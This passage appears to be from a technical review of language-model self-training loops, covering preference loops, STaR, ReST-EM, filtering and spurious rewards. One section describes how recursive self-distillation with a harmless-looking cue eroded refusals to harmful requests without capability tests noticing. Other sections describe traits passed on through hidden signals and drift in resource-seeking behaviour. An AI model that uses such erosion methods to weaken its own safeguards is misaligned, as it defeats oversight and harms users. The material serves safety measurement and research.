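The zero-gradient identity explains much of this pattern. At the start of a round, the average push on the parameters is proportional to the average of ∇log p over the preferred replies minus its average over the rejected ones. In the continuing loop, the preferred replies come from the model being trained, so their average is roughly zero, and the whole push comes from moving away from the rejected replies. Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of its replies and the latest one in 30%. The push on the log-odds of flattery is then proportional to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When the latest model reaches 60%, the push is proportional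 to 0.5, so it gets stronger as the trait grows.

In the restarting loop, the rejected replies come from the model in training and cancel out. That leaves the preferred replies, so each round begins as plain imitation of the previous model. Training always restarts with flattery at 10%, so flattery can grow only if a single round takes the model past its predecessor.

Restarting doesn't guarantee safety, though. If each round ran until the loss reached its minimum, the new model would be

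p_new(y) ∝ p₀(y) × [p_latest(y) / p₀(y)]^(1/β),

where p₀ is the original model. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the latest model's distance from the original, measured in log-odds, by ten. Roe and colleagues trained for one pass over a small set of pairs, which probably stopped far short of that. The only restarted runs in which they saw growth combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second round.

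### A cue that only the teacher sees

A later result makes it harder to conclude that traits are stable without selection. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) start with models that refuse harmful requests and train them on their own unfiltered answers. The resulting models comply with nearly all such requests.

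The experiments used two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, and 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. In the off-policy version, the model answers a request with a short cue added to the prompt. It then takes one training step towards giving the same token probabilities without the cue, and the updated model answers the next request. This is context distillation with a teacher that is updated after every answer. In the on-policy version, the model writes its answer without the cue, and the cue affects only the probabilities that the model trains towards. Nobody judges the answers in either version.

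Off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. This took only four passes through the 20 requests for Phi-4 (80 training steps) and six for Qwen3 (120 steps). The cue "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests, raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%. The models' scores on school mathematics and on following instructions didn't fall, so a test of general capabilities would not have detected the change.

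The cue could also come from a simulated user, played by another model with instructions to accept refusals. In the off-policy version, the user only stated a style preference, such as clear explanations, before Qwen3 answered, and compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, the user praised every answer, including unsafe ones, and compliance reached as much as 55%.

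As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the cue "Do not help with my request". Compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level. The direction of change depends on the cue, and repeated training on these requests doesn't always erode refusals. But this cue pushes the model towards refusing, so the control doesn't show what happens when nothing pushes it either way.

Two other controls removed the recursion. In one, the teacher was always the original model with the cue. In the other, the models trained with the ordinary next-token loss on the teacher's first 20 answers. Neither raised compliance, so the effect requires a teacher that changes with the student.

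This is hard to explain by simple compounding. In the earlier example of context distillation, an instruction lowered the odds of flattery by the same factor each round. But "Excellent" initially left the models' compliance about the same or reduced it, so repeating that effect should not have made them comply more. The cue's influence must have changed as the model changed. As an initial hypothesis, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that these shifts build up. The models did diverge from the originals mainly in those tokens, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why the shift increases compliance.

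The headline figures are also peak values, which makes them higher than those of a typical stage of training. Models that train for long enough in this loop produce nonsense or echo the cue, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded every stage at which more than 5% of answers were degenerate. From the remaining stages, they picked the one with the highest combined compliance score on held-out questions from two benchmarks. Choosing the peak can't account for a rise of more than 60 points, however, and the control cue showed no such rise under the same rule.

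How far the result generalises depends more on the choice of prompts. In preliminary exploration, the same training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, which is reassuring because most self-training uses ordinary prompts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless prompts that raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%, but only by searching for prompts with that effect. When they mixed 15 random harmless prompts with 5 harmful ones, off-policy training still raised compliance to 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4, while on-policy training lowered Qwen3's compliance to 14%.

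The experiments did not include a run of the recursive loop without a cue. Such a run would be uninformative because the loss compares the model's full token probabilities with and without the cue. Without a cue the two are identical, so the model would not change, apart from the effects of weight decay and rounding errors. A useful control would have to train on the sampled tokens, as plain imitation does.

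The experiment refutes the claim that a steady change in a disposition requires a verifier, but it is consistent with the zero-gradient identity, because the cue makes the training targets differ from the student's own distribution. The change came from a transmission bias that the experimenter added, and the direction of the bias surprised everyone involved.

### Traits in text that doesn't show them

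So far, the share of flattering replies in the training set has indicated what the next model learns. Cloud and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) showed that a model can also pass on a trait through text that contains no sign of it, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a number. A student model that trains on the remaining numbers, without seeing the instruction, can then start naming cats as its favourite animal.

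Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on a shared starting model. The zero-gradient identity gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change Δ. To a first approximation, the teacher produces output y with probability

p(y) × [1 + Δ·∇log p(y)],

where p is the student's distribution. The student's average gradient on the teacher's text is the average of ∇log p(y) under these probabilities. The part that comes from the 1 is zero, as usual. The inner product of what remains with Δ is the average of [Δ·∇log p(y)]², which can't be negative. A small training step on the teacher's text therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. This applies to the parameters as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will follow.

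A shared starting model helps traits transfer a lot, but it isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia models, open models built for research. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student. Among those students, the median gain over a matched control was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and training data order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of only 0.8 points.

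Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile and attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training with Qwen's default system prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in only 13% with an empty one, close to the untrained model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA.

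When a loop retrains the original model in every round, teacher and student always share a starting point. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran such a loop for ten generations. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original for each later generation, using only its predecessor's number sequences. The share of replies about animals that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 replies. These rates come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences, so a typical teacher might pass on less of the preference.

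A trait can therefore survive a restart from the original model even when the text doesn't show it. If a developer rewards flattery for a while, then deletes every flattering reply and trains the original model on the rest, some of the flattery may remain. But the trait weakened along the chain. Subliminal learning explains how imitation can preserve a disposition that a model already has, but gives no reason to expect imitation to create a new one.

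### How to show that nothing changed

Finding no significant change isn't the same as showing that there was none, because a small or noisy test can miss a large change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts standard methods from measurement science to this problem. (Kaplan uses "drift" for any change in a disposition, not only for change by chance.)

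The method starts by asking an unchanged model the same questions twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The noise is used to calculate the minimum detectable change, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 times the standard error, so halving it takes four times as many independent questions. Paraphrases of one question don't count as independent, because a model tends to answer them alike. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models that gave it less often, the limit was between about 6.5 and 11 points.

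Detecting small changes takes far larger tests. The 51/49 filter produced a rise from 10% to 11.1% in three rounds, and detecting that rise would take roughly 12,000 different prompts per model, with one reply to each.

If the test detects no change, the next step is to calculate an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the difference. For example, if flattery rises by 1 point with an interval from −2 to +4, the bound is ±4 points. The result then supports a claim that flattery changed by less than 4 points, but not that it changed by less than 2. Ideally, the experimenter decides beforehand how large a change would matter.

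By this standard, Roe and colleagues' null result is fairly weak. Their 15-point threshold suits a search for runaway growth, but a trait that rose by one point per round would still count as steady after ten rounds. Testing each trait with only 12 prompts also makes such changes easy to miss.

An equivalence bound for one trained model also doesn't describe the training procedure. A study of the procedure has to count each whole run, with its own random seed, as one independent observation. In the earlier example with 1,000 replies per round, drift gave the rate of flattery a standard deviation of 3 points after ten rounds. Even with enough test prompts to measure each run perfectly, five runs would typically bound the average change only to about ±3 points, and 20 runs to about ±1.2.

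Finally, a bound holds only under the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and measured whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, it was within ±3 points of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than that copy. Similarly, Vo and colleagues found that their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls when the system prompt was empty, but their internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers.

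### The missing control

Both sides can accept nearly all of these results. Traits mostly fade or hold steady when models imitate their own text, and a cue can change them drastically without any filter. They still disagree about whether a loop with neither a filter nor a cue consistently shifts traits in a particular direction, and whether that shift is large enough to matter. The repeated growth of hopelessness suggests that it sometimes is, but those runs used small samples, began from specially seeded models and often ended in gibberish.

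The most direct test would repeat the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues with the same models, requests and number of steps, keeping the cue in one arm and removing it from the other. Both arms would train with the next-token loss on tokens sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The comparison would need about 20 runs per arm and an equivalence bound fixed in advance, such as ±5 points of compliance.

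If compliance rose with the cue and the average change without it stayed within the bound, the cue would explain the direction of the change, and imitation alone would not have changed refusals. If compliance also rose in most of the runs without a cue, the learner itself would have a bias, and the strong form of the selection view would be wrong. If the runs without a cue scattered widely in both directions, that would point to drift, which is quite plausible because each training step uses a single answer.

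The same design could include a filter, but it would then need an extra control arm, because a filter shrinks the training set, which by itself increases drift. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) handles this by comparing a selection rule's effect on a model's behaviour with the effect of randomly selecting the same amount of data. For a loop that discards 60% of its outputs for being wrong, the right control is a loop that discards 60% at random.

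## Whether the filter does the work in bootstrapping and rejection sampling

When a model trains on its own correct answers and improves, the obvious explanation is that the filter removed the wrong ones. But the model has also imitated its own text, and imitation alone can raise or lower a score. A random control like the one just described, trained on the same number of outputs from the same pool, separates the two. The total change then splits into two parts:

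filtered − original = (random − original) + (filtered − random).

The first bracket is the effect of imitation, including any effect of the sampling settings. The second is the effect of the filter.

Even this control doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because a filter on answers also changes the mix of questions. Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to each of two problems, and it solves one 90% of the time and the other 5%. The filter keeps about 29 solutions to the easy problem and one or two to the hard one, whereas a random sample contains both problems about equally often. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this tilt towards easy prompts to giving every prompt the same number of samples. To remove it from the comparison, an experimenter would have to draw as many random solutions to each question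 as the filter keeps.

The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2023, and their original experiments had no such controls. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the differences between the methods still matter.

### Search in expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network to play Hex on a 9×9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges with stones. A tree search played 10,000 simulated games from each position, spending more of them on moves that had done well so far. The network then learned to predict how often the search had tried each move. If 6,000 of the simulations began with a certain move, the network's target for that move was 60%. The training set included every sampled position.

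The trained network in turn guided the next search, by adding a bonus to each move's score:

100 × p(move) / (n + 1),

where p(move) is the network's probability for the move and n is how often the search has already tried it. The bonus steers early simulations towards moves the network favours, then fades as results come in. A search with this guidance won 97% of its games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

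Two comparisons show how much the search contributed. A network trained to imitate a fixed, unguided search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With expert iteration, where the search improved along with the network, later networks comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. Anthony and colleagues also trained an identical network by policy gradient, with winning as the reward. Both methods used the rules of Hex to decide who had won, but expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level on average over five runs.

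The search selects moves in a sense, since it gives more weight to those that lead to simulated wins. But it can also find a strong move that the network would almost never play. Such a move would probably never appear in a handful of sampled games, so a filter on those games could not select it.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

Zelikman and colleagues used a similar loop to train GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in words. They gave the model a few worked examples, and it wrote a rationale (its reasoning steps) and an answer for each question. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer, according to an answer key. When the model got a question wrong, it tried again with the right answer as a hint, a step they called rationalisation. If the new rationale ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint.

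Rationalisation is therefore context distillation followed by a filter. It addresses a limit of rejection sampling, which provides no training text for questions the model always gets wrong.

The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
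| Correct answers only, without rationales | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The hints raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K. In a third task, adding two whole numbers, they mainly sped up learning. The model learned sums of several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it generally had to learn one length before it made progress on the next.

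None of these models trained on unfiltered rationales, so the table can't show how much the filter contributed. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from practice with the format. Changing the format of the training prompts to include the worked examples raised the CommonsenseQA score without hints from 60.9% to 68.8%, a larger difference than the hints made.

The filter also let through bad reasoning, because a guess among five choices is right 20% of the time. If a model reasoned soundly on 40% of the questions and guessed on the rest, about 23% of the rationales that passed would be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, but this consistently produced worse models, which they attribute to the larger number of right answers with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw the same problem when they tried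 rationalisation in preliminary experiments, and left it out of their own method.

### Repeated rejection sampling

That method, ReST-EM, repeats rejection sampling for several rounds and retrains the original model in each round. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in the form known by that name since 2023, is one round of this loop.

Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 language models to sample 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. To limit bias towards easy problems, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. The larger of their two models gained 6.3 points on the MATH test set and 6.4 on the APPS test set.

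Repeating the loop helped on MATH, where accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. One round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%. This fits the earlier argument that progress stalls without new samples from the improved model, but the differences are small and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while the score on the training problems kept rising. They suspect overfitting, since APPS had only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

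Their main comparison was with human-written solutions. For about 5,000 MATH questions, they trained one model on a single human solution per question and another on a single correct solution generated by the model itself. Training on the model's own solutions worked better. Both sets covered the same questions with one correct solution each, so the comparison shows the effect of who wrote the solutions, not the effect of filtering for correctness.

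The sampling settings alone probably don't explain the gains. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-k of 40, but they measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Neither the temperature nor the top-k cutoff changes which token is most probable, so a model that learned its unfiltered samples perfectly would give the same greedy answers as before. Imperfect learning could still have changed those answers, but measuring that effect would have required a training run on unfiltered samples.

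### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, compared filters of different quality with random selection at equal data sizes. They began with a theory of a simple classifier that learns from machine-made labels. Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong, and the filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The filtered set contains more correct labels than wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

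p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a classifier trained on generated labels has 100% accuracy if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a certain limit, and 0% if it is above. Without a filter, the limit is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%.

The jump is abrupt because the classifier always picks one of two labels. A language model that samples its answers would change gradually, following the earlier reweighting formula. If 60% of its answers were wrong, the same filter would produce a training set in which 67% were right. In both cases, the filter's effect depends on the ratio of ψ to φ, so an imperfect filter can be good enough.

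One experiment used small transformers that predicted the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. The first model, trained on 200,000 correct examples, was within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of matrices. When it listed its 50 best candidates for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of them, but the candidate it ranked highest was right for only 19.2%. The model could therefore produce many better answers than the ones it ranked highest, but its probabilities didn't identify them.

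New models then trained from scratch on between 1 million and 10 million of the first model's predictions. Without a filter, even 10 million predictions produced a model worse than the first. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million predictions, the new model overtook the first one when the limit in the formula reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct prediction and about 54% of the wrong ones. These results, averaged over five runs, are strong evidence that the filter mattered. However, the data contained only one prediction per matrix, so the filter also favoured matrices that the first model was more likely to get right.

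A second experiment used news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. They selected summaries in four ways: by word overlap with the professional summary, by the lowest perplexity according to the same model, by the lowest perplexity according to a fine-tuned Llama-3, or at random. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, per token.)

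Training on a random set of model-written summaries, equal in size to the original training data, gave a worse model than the one that wrote them. Training on the eighth of the model-written summaries with the most word overlap with professional summaries gave a better model than training on all 307,000 professional summaries. But because this filter compared the model's summaries with the professional ones, it brought in outside information without putting any human text into the training set.

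Selecting summaries by Llama-3's perplexity worked about as well as selecting at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, whereas selecting by Llama-2's own perplexity improved on the original Llama-2 model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to choose articles that were easy to learn from, and that the new articles supplied information. If so, some of the benefit came from choosing better articles rather than better summaries of them.

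### Filters that add little

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, found almost no benefit from a perplexity filter. They continued pre-training two open OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on free-form text the models had written, in three rounds of a billion tokens each. The models wrote each text either without a prompt or as a continuation of 3 or 64 tokens from their original training data.

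The average score on six benchmarks fell in every unfiltered run. The 7B model fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 after three rounds, and the 13B model from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In the filtered runs, the 7B model generated 3 billion tokens and trained for one round on a third of them, either those with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

| Training text for the 7B model, one round | Average score |
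|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 |
| Lowest-perplexity third | 59.8 |
| Middle third | 59.9 |
| Highest-perplexity third | 59.5 |

All four training sets contained a billion tokens, so their size can't explain the differences. At best, the filter prevented a loss of 0.4 points, which may be noise. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement in other studies probably comes from "external intelligence" that people build into the pipeline. Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because they tested a single kind of filter, and the eigenvalue experiment had already shown that a model's own probabilities reveal little about correctness. A filter that checked facts might have done better.

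The training procedure may also account for some of the decline. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the 13B model on a billion tokens of real text, its average score was 65.1 or 65.3, depending on the corpus, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. Since even real text didn't raise the score, a fairer estimate of the harm from self-written text in that round is the difference between these results, 0.6 to 0.8 points.

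Adapala (2025), in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, reports a more dramatic result from a much smaller experiment. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarised 100 scientific articles in each of five rounds and trained on the summaries. One version trained on all of them. A second trained only on those that passed a filter based on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and a third trained on a random selection of the same size. Adapala ran each version three times and tested it on 50 other articles.

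The 6.6% improvement from the filter reported in the paper's abstract is measured from a low point after the first round, when ROUGE-L was 0.1638. The original model scored 0.1746, and so did the filtered model at the end. The unfiltered model fell to 0.1684 and the randomly filtered one to 0.1672. The filter therefore prevented a decline in ROUGE-L but did not raise it above the original model's score, although two other automatic measures rose slightly above their starting values.

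The filter's design makes even this result puzzling. It accepted summaries below the threshold with a probability of one minus the model's recent average score. Adapala calls this probability small, but with average scores near 0.17 it would be about 83%. If half of the summaries were below the threshold, they would still make up about 45% of those that passed, so the filter would barely change the training set. Either the actual filter was stricter than the formula, or much of the difference between the versions is due to chance.

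### Self-checked answers in three subjects

Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions, with a separate model for each subject. Unfiltered training lowered the programming scores but raised the mathematics and science scores. The filters were checks by the model itself. Lee and Liang varied the number of answers per question (1, 4 or 8) and the number of times each check had to succeed (1, 3 or 5), which gave nine filtered versions.

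The featured version, which was the strictest and had the most answers, had the best overall results in mathematics and programming. The average over all nine versions better indicates what a typical filter adds.

| Average change on two held-out tests, in points | No filter | Average of nine filtered versions | Eight answers, five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +3.9 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +3.6 | +5.6 |
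| Programming | −1.6 | +2.3 | +4.2 |

In science, a typical filter added almost nothing to the gain from imitation. In mathematics it added about 1.6 points, and in programming it turned a loss into a gain. The featured version's large lead is partly the result of choosing the best of nine noisy results. On the 2026 AIME, the gain was 10.0 points with eight answers and five checks, but 1.7 with eight answers and three checks. A slightly stricter filter is unlikely to cause such a large difference by itself.

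Lee and Liang include an unfiltered version but no random selection of the same size as the filtered set. This matters because the number of training steps was fixed, so a model with fewer answers trains on each one more often. In the featured runs, the models trained for up to 4,000 steps of 64 answers. With one answer per question, that is up to 28 passes through the programming set but about five through the mathematics set. Overfitting might explain some of the harm from unfiltered programming answers, though Lee and Liang reduced this risk by using separate problems to choose the best stage of training.

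Even for the "unfiltered" version, Lee and Liang first removed answers that broke off in the middle of the reasoning or had no final answer, before any of the checks. Some of the gains in mathematics and science may come from this step, because a model that finishes its answers more often will score higher.

More data didn't always help. When several answers to a question passed every check, training on all of them raised mathematics scores by 4.9 points on average, while training on only the first raised them by 8.4. Lee and Liang suggest that the larger set was repetitive or gave too much weight to questions with many accepted answers. Singh and colleagues used a cap to limit the same overweighting.

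### Rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones

Rejection sampling does not train the model on wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning can also make them less likely. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this adds by training two models on mathematics problems with several methods. They sampled four answers per problem and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks.

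| Method | Answers it learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (rejection sampling) | Correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient) | Correct and wrong | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong, from problems with both | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ trains only on correct answers. It corrects for the fact that the model changes while it trains on a batch, and it limits how much any one answer can contribute. It achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama. The correction and the limit together added 3.8 points on Qwen, far more than training on wrong answers as well did.

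GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the problem has no effect. Plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 instead pushes down the probability of every answer. Xiong and colleagues found that dropping these problems from plain policy gradient accounted for most of GRPO's advantage. The zero-gradient identity may explain this result, because when the model almost never solves a problem, nearly every answer gets the same reward of −1, so the updates mostly cancel out on average and add noise.

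Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update, so rewarding correct answers with 1 should have the same expected effect as penalising wrong ones with −1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and one parameter controls the log-odds of a correct answer. Rewarding correct answers raises the parameter by 0.9 in one sample out of ten, and penalising wrong answers raises it by 0.1 in nine samples out of ten, so both raise it by an average of 0.09 per sample.

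Learning from correct answers and learning from wrong ones can produce quite different models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight answers each. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones. Learning from correct answers raised pass@1, but the model did worse than the original when allowed more than eight attempts per problem. Learning from wrong answers raised pass@1 by a comparable amount and kept pass@256 at least about as high as the original model's.

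The gap was wider with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Penalising wrong answers brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved with the reasoning mode on. Rewarding correct answers didn't improve the model.

Since the expected first step is the same, the difference must come from noise, from making several updates on each batch, or from details of the training algorithm. Drift is a plausible cause. If a problem has five valid solutions and only two happen to appear in the sample, rewarding those two takes probability away from the other three. Over many rounds, the model may lose most of its valid solutions by chance. Penalising wrong answers avoids this, because a valid solution can gain probability without appearing in the sample. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of single tokens similarly shows that lowering a wrong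 token's probability spreads the lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were.

Xiong and colleagues also saw variety fall fastest when the model learned only from correct answers. RAFT++, which trains this way, improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations, once the entropy of its outputs had dropped. But filtering doesn't always lead to this loss of variety. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts per problem they tested. They ran only a few rounds, restarted from the original model each time and kept up to ten solutions per problem, all of which may have helped preserve variety.

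Wrong answers also differ in how useful they are for training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during one critical phase of training, an additional wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional correct one, and that near misses are especially useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A pass-or-fail verifier can't separate near misses from nonsense, because it gives both the same score.

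### Why unfiltered text sometimes helps

Simple self-distillation, which trains a model on its own untested answers, improved programming scores by up to 13 points. This is compatible with the evidence for filters because the two bracketed terms in the opening formula can vary independently. A loop can improve through imitation without a filter, and adding a filter can improve it further.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares the effects of selection and imitation unusually cleanly, although the training text came from another model, DeepSeek's R1. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 of R1's correct solutions and another on 19,000 of its wrong solutions to the same problems. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 10.0% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The model trained on correct solutions scored only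 5 to 10 points higher than the one trained on wrong solutions across the benchmarks.

Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct final answers. R1's wrong solutions still contain useful habits, such as checking a result and trying another approach, and the model could learn these from either set. A model that trains on its own text has less to gain this way, because it already has the habits it is imitating. It can still benefit if the sampling settings remove unlikely mistakes or the training set leaves out unfinished answers.

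Few of the studies matched their training sets this closely.

| Study | Equal amounts of text with and without the filter | Same mix of questions |
|---|---|---|
| STaR and ReST-EM | No unfiltered version | No unfiltered version |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Yes | Free-form text, mostly without questions |
| Adapala | Yes, with random selection | No |
| Lee and Liang | Not controlled | Not controlled |
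| *Unearthing Gems from Stones* | Yes, correct against wrong | Yes, but another model wrote the text |

The filters that clearly beat random selection used information that the model's probabilities didn't contain, such as the true eigenvalues or professional summaries. Filters based on perplexity made little difference to OLMo-2, and the one that helped Llama-2 may have worked by choosing easier articles. Lee and Liang's self-checks fall in between because they used no outside information but had the model examine each answer instead of relying on the answer's probability.

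A direct test could use programming problems, where simple self-distillation and Lee and Liang's unfiltered training had opposite results. Researchers would sample solutions with each study's settings, use unit tests to select the correct ones, and draw the same number at random for each problem. They would then train a model several times on each of the four sets. Comparing the models trained on the two random sets would measure the effect of the sampling settings, and comparing models trained on correct and random solutions from the same settings would measure the effect of the filter.

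## What random and wrong rewards reveal

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the reward for right answers with worse and worse substitutes. In one run, a simulated coin toss decided every reward, and the model's accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points. If selection works because the filter's decisions carry information, a reward that carries none should have changed nothing on average.

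### From correct answers to coin tosses

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 mathematics questions, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
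| Majority | The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The original model's most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

All of these rewards except the coin toss depend on what the model wrote. The format reward favours finished answers. The incorrect reward favours wrong answers that the model is likely to give, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these are close to the right one. Gains from either reward are therefore compatible with the selection view.

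The results did not carry over to most other models. Two OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with random, incorrect and format rewards. Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

### Why the coin toss should cancel out

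GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage A, which sets how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group),

where the group is the 16 answers to one question. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and a coin treats all answers alike, so each answer's expected advantage is zero. The toss is also independent of the answer, which lets the average update split into two factors:

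average of A × ∇log p(y) = (average of A) × (average of ∇log p(y)) = 0.

The second factor is also zero when the model in training wrote the answers, by the zero-gradient identity. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised answers are right as well, so the share of right answers among those rewarded doesn't explain why random rewards help.

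When the chance of a reward was zero, the model didn't change at all, because GRPO makes every advantage exactly zero when the reward is constant. There was also no noise, unlike in the run that penalised every output. With a chance of one in a thousand, only about one question per step had a rewarded answer. That answer had an advantage of 3.9, and the other 15 answers to the question had −0.26 each. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points eventually, but more slowly. Either noise produced the gains, or something in the update rule kept the positive and negative pushes from cancelling.

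### How clipping can favour likely outputs

Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Their runs made eight updates on each batch of answers, so after the first update the model in training was no longer the one that wrote them. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises

min(R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where clip keeps R between 0.8 and 1.2. If an answer has a positive advantage, training stops raising a token once R passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, training stops lowering the token once R falls below 0.8.

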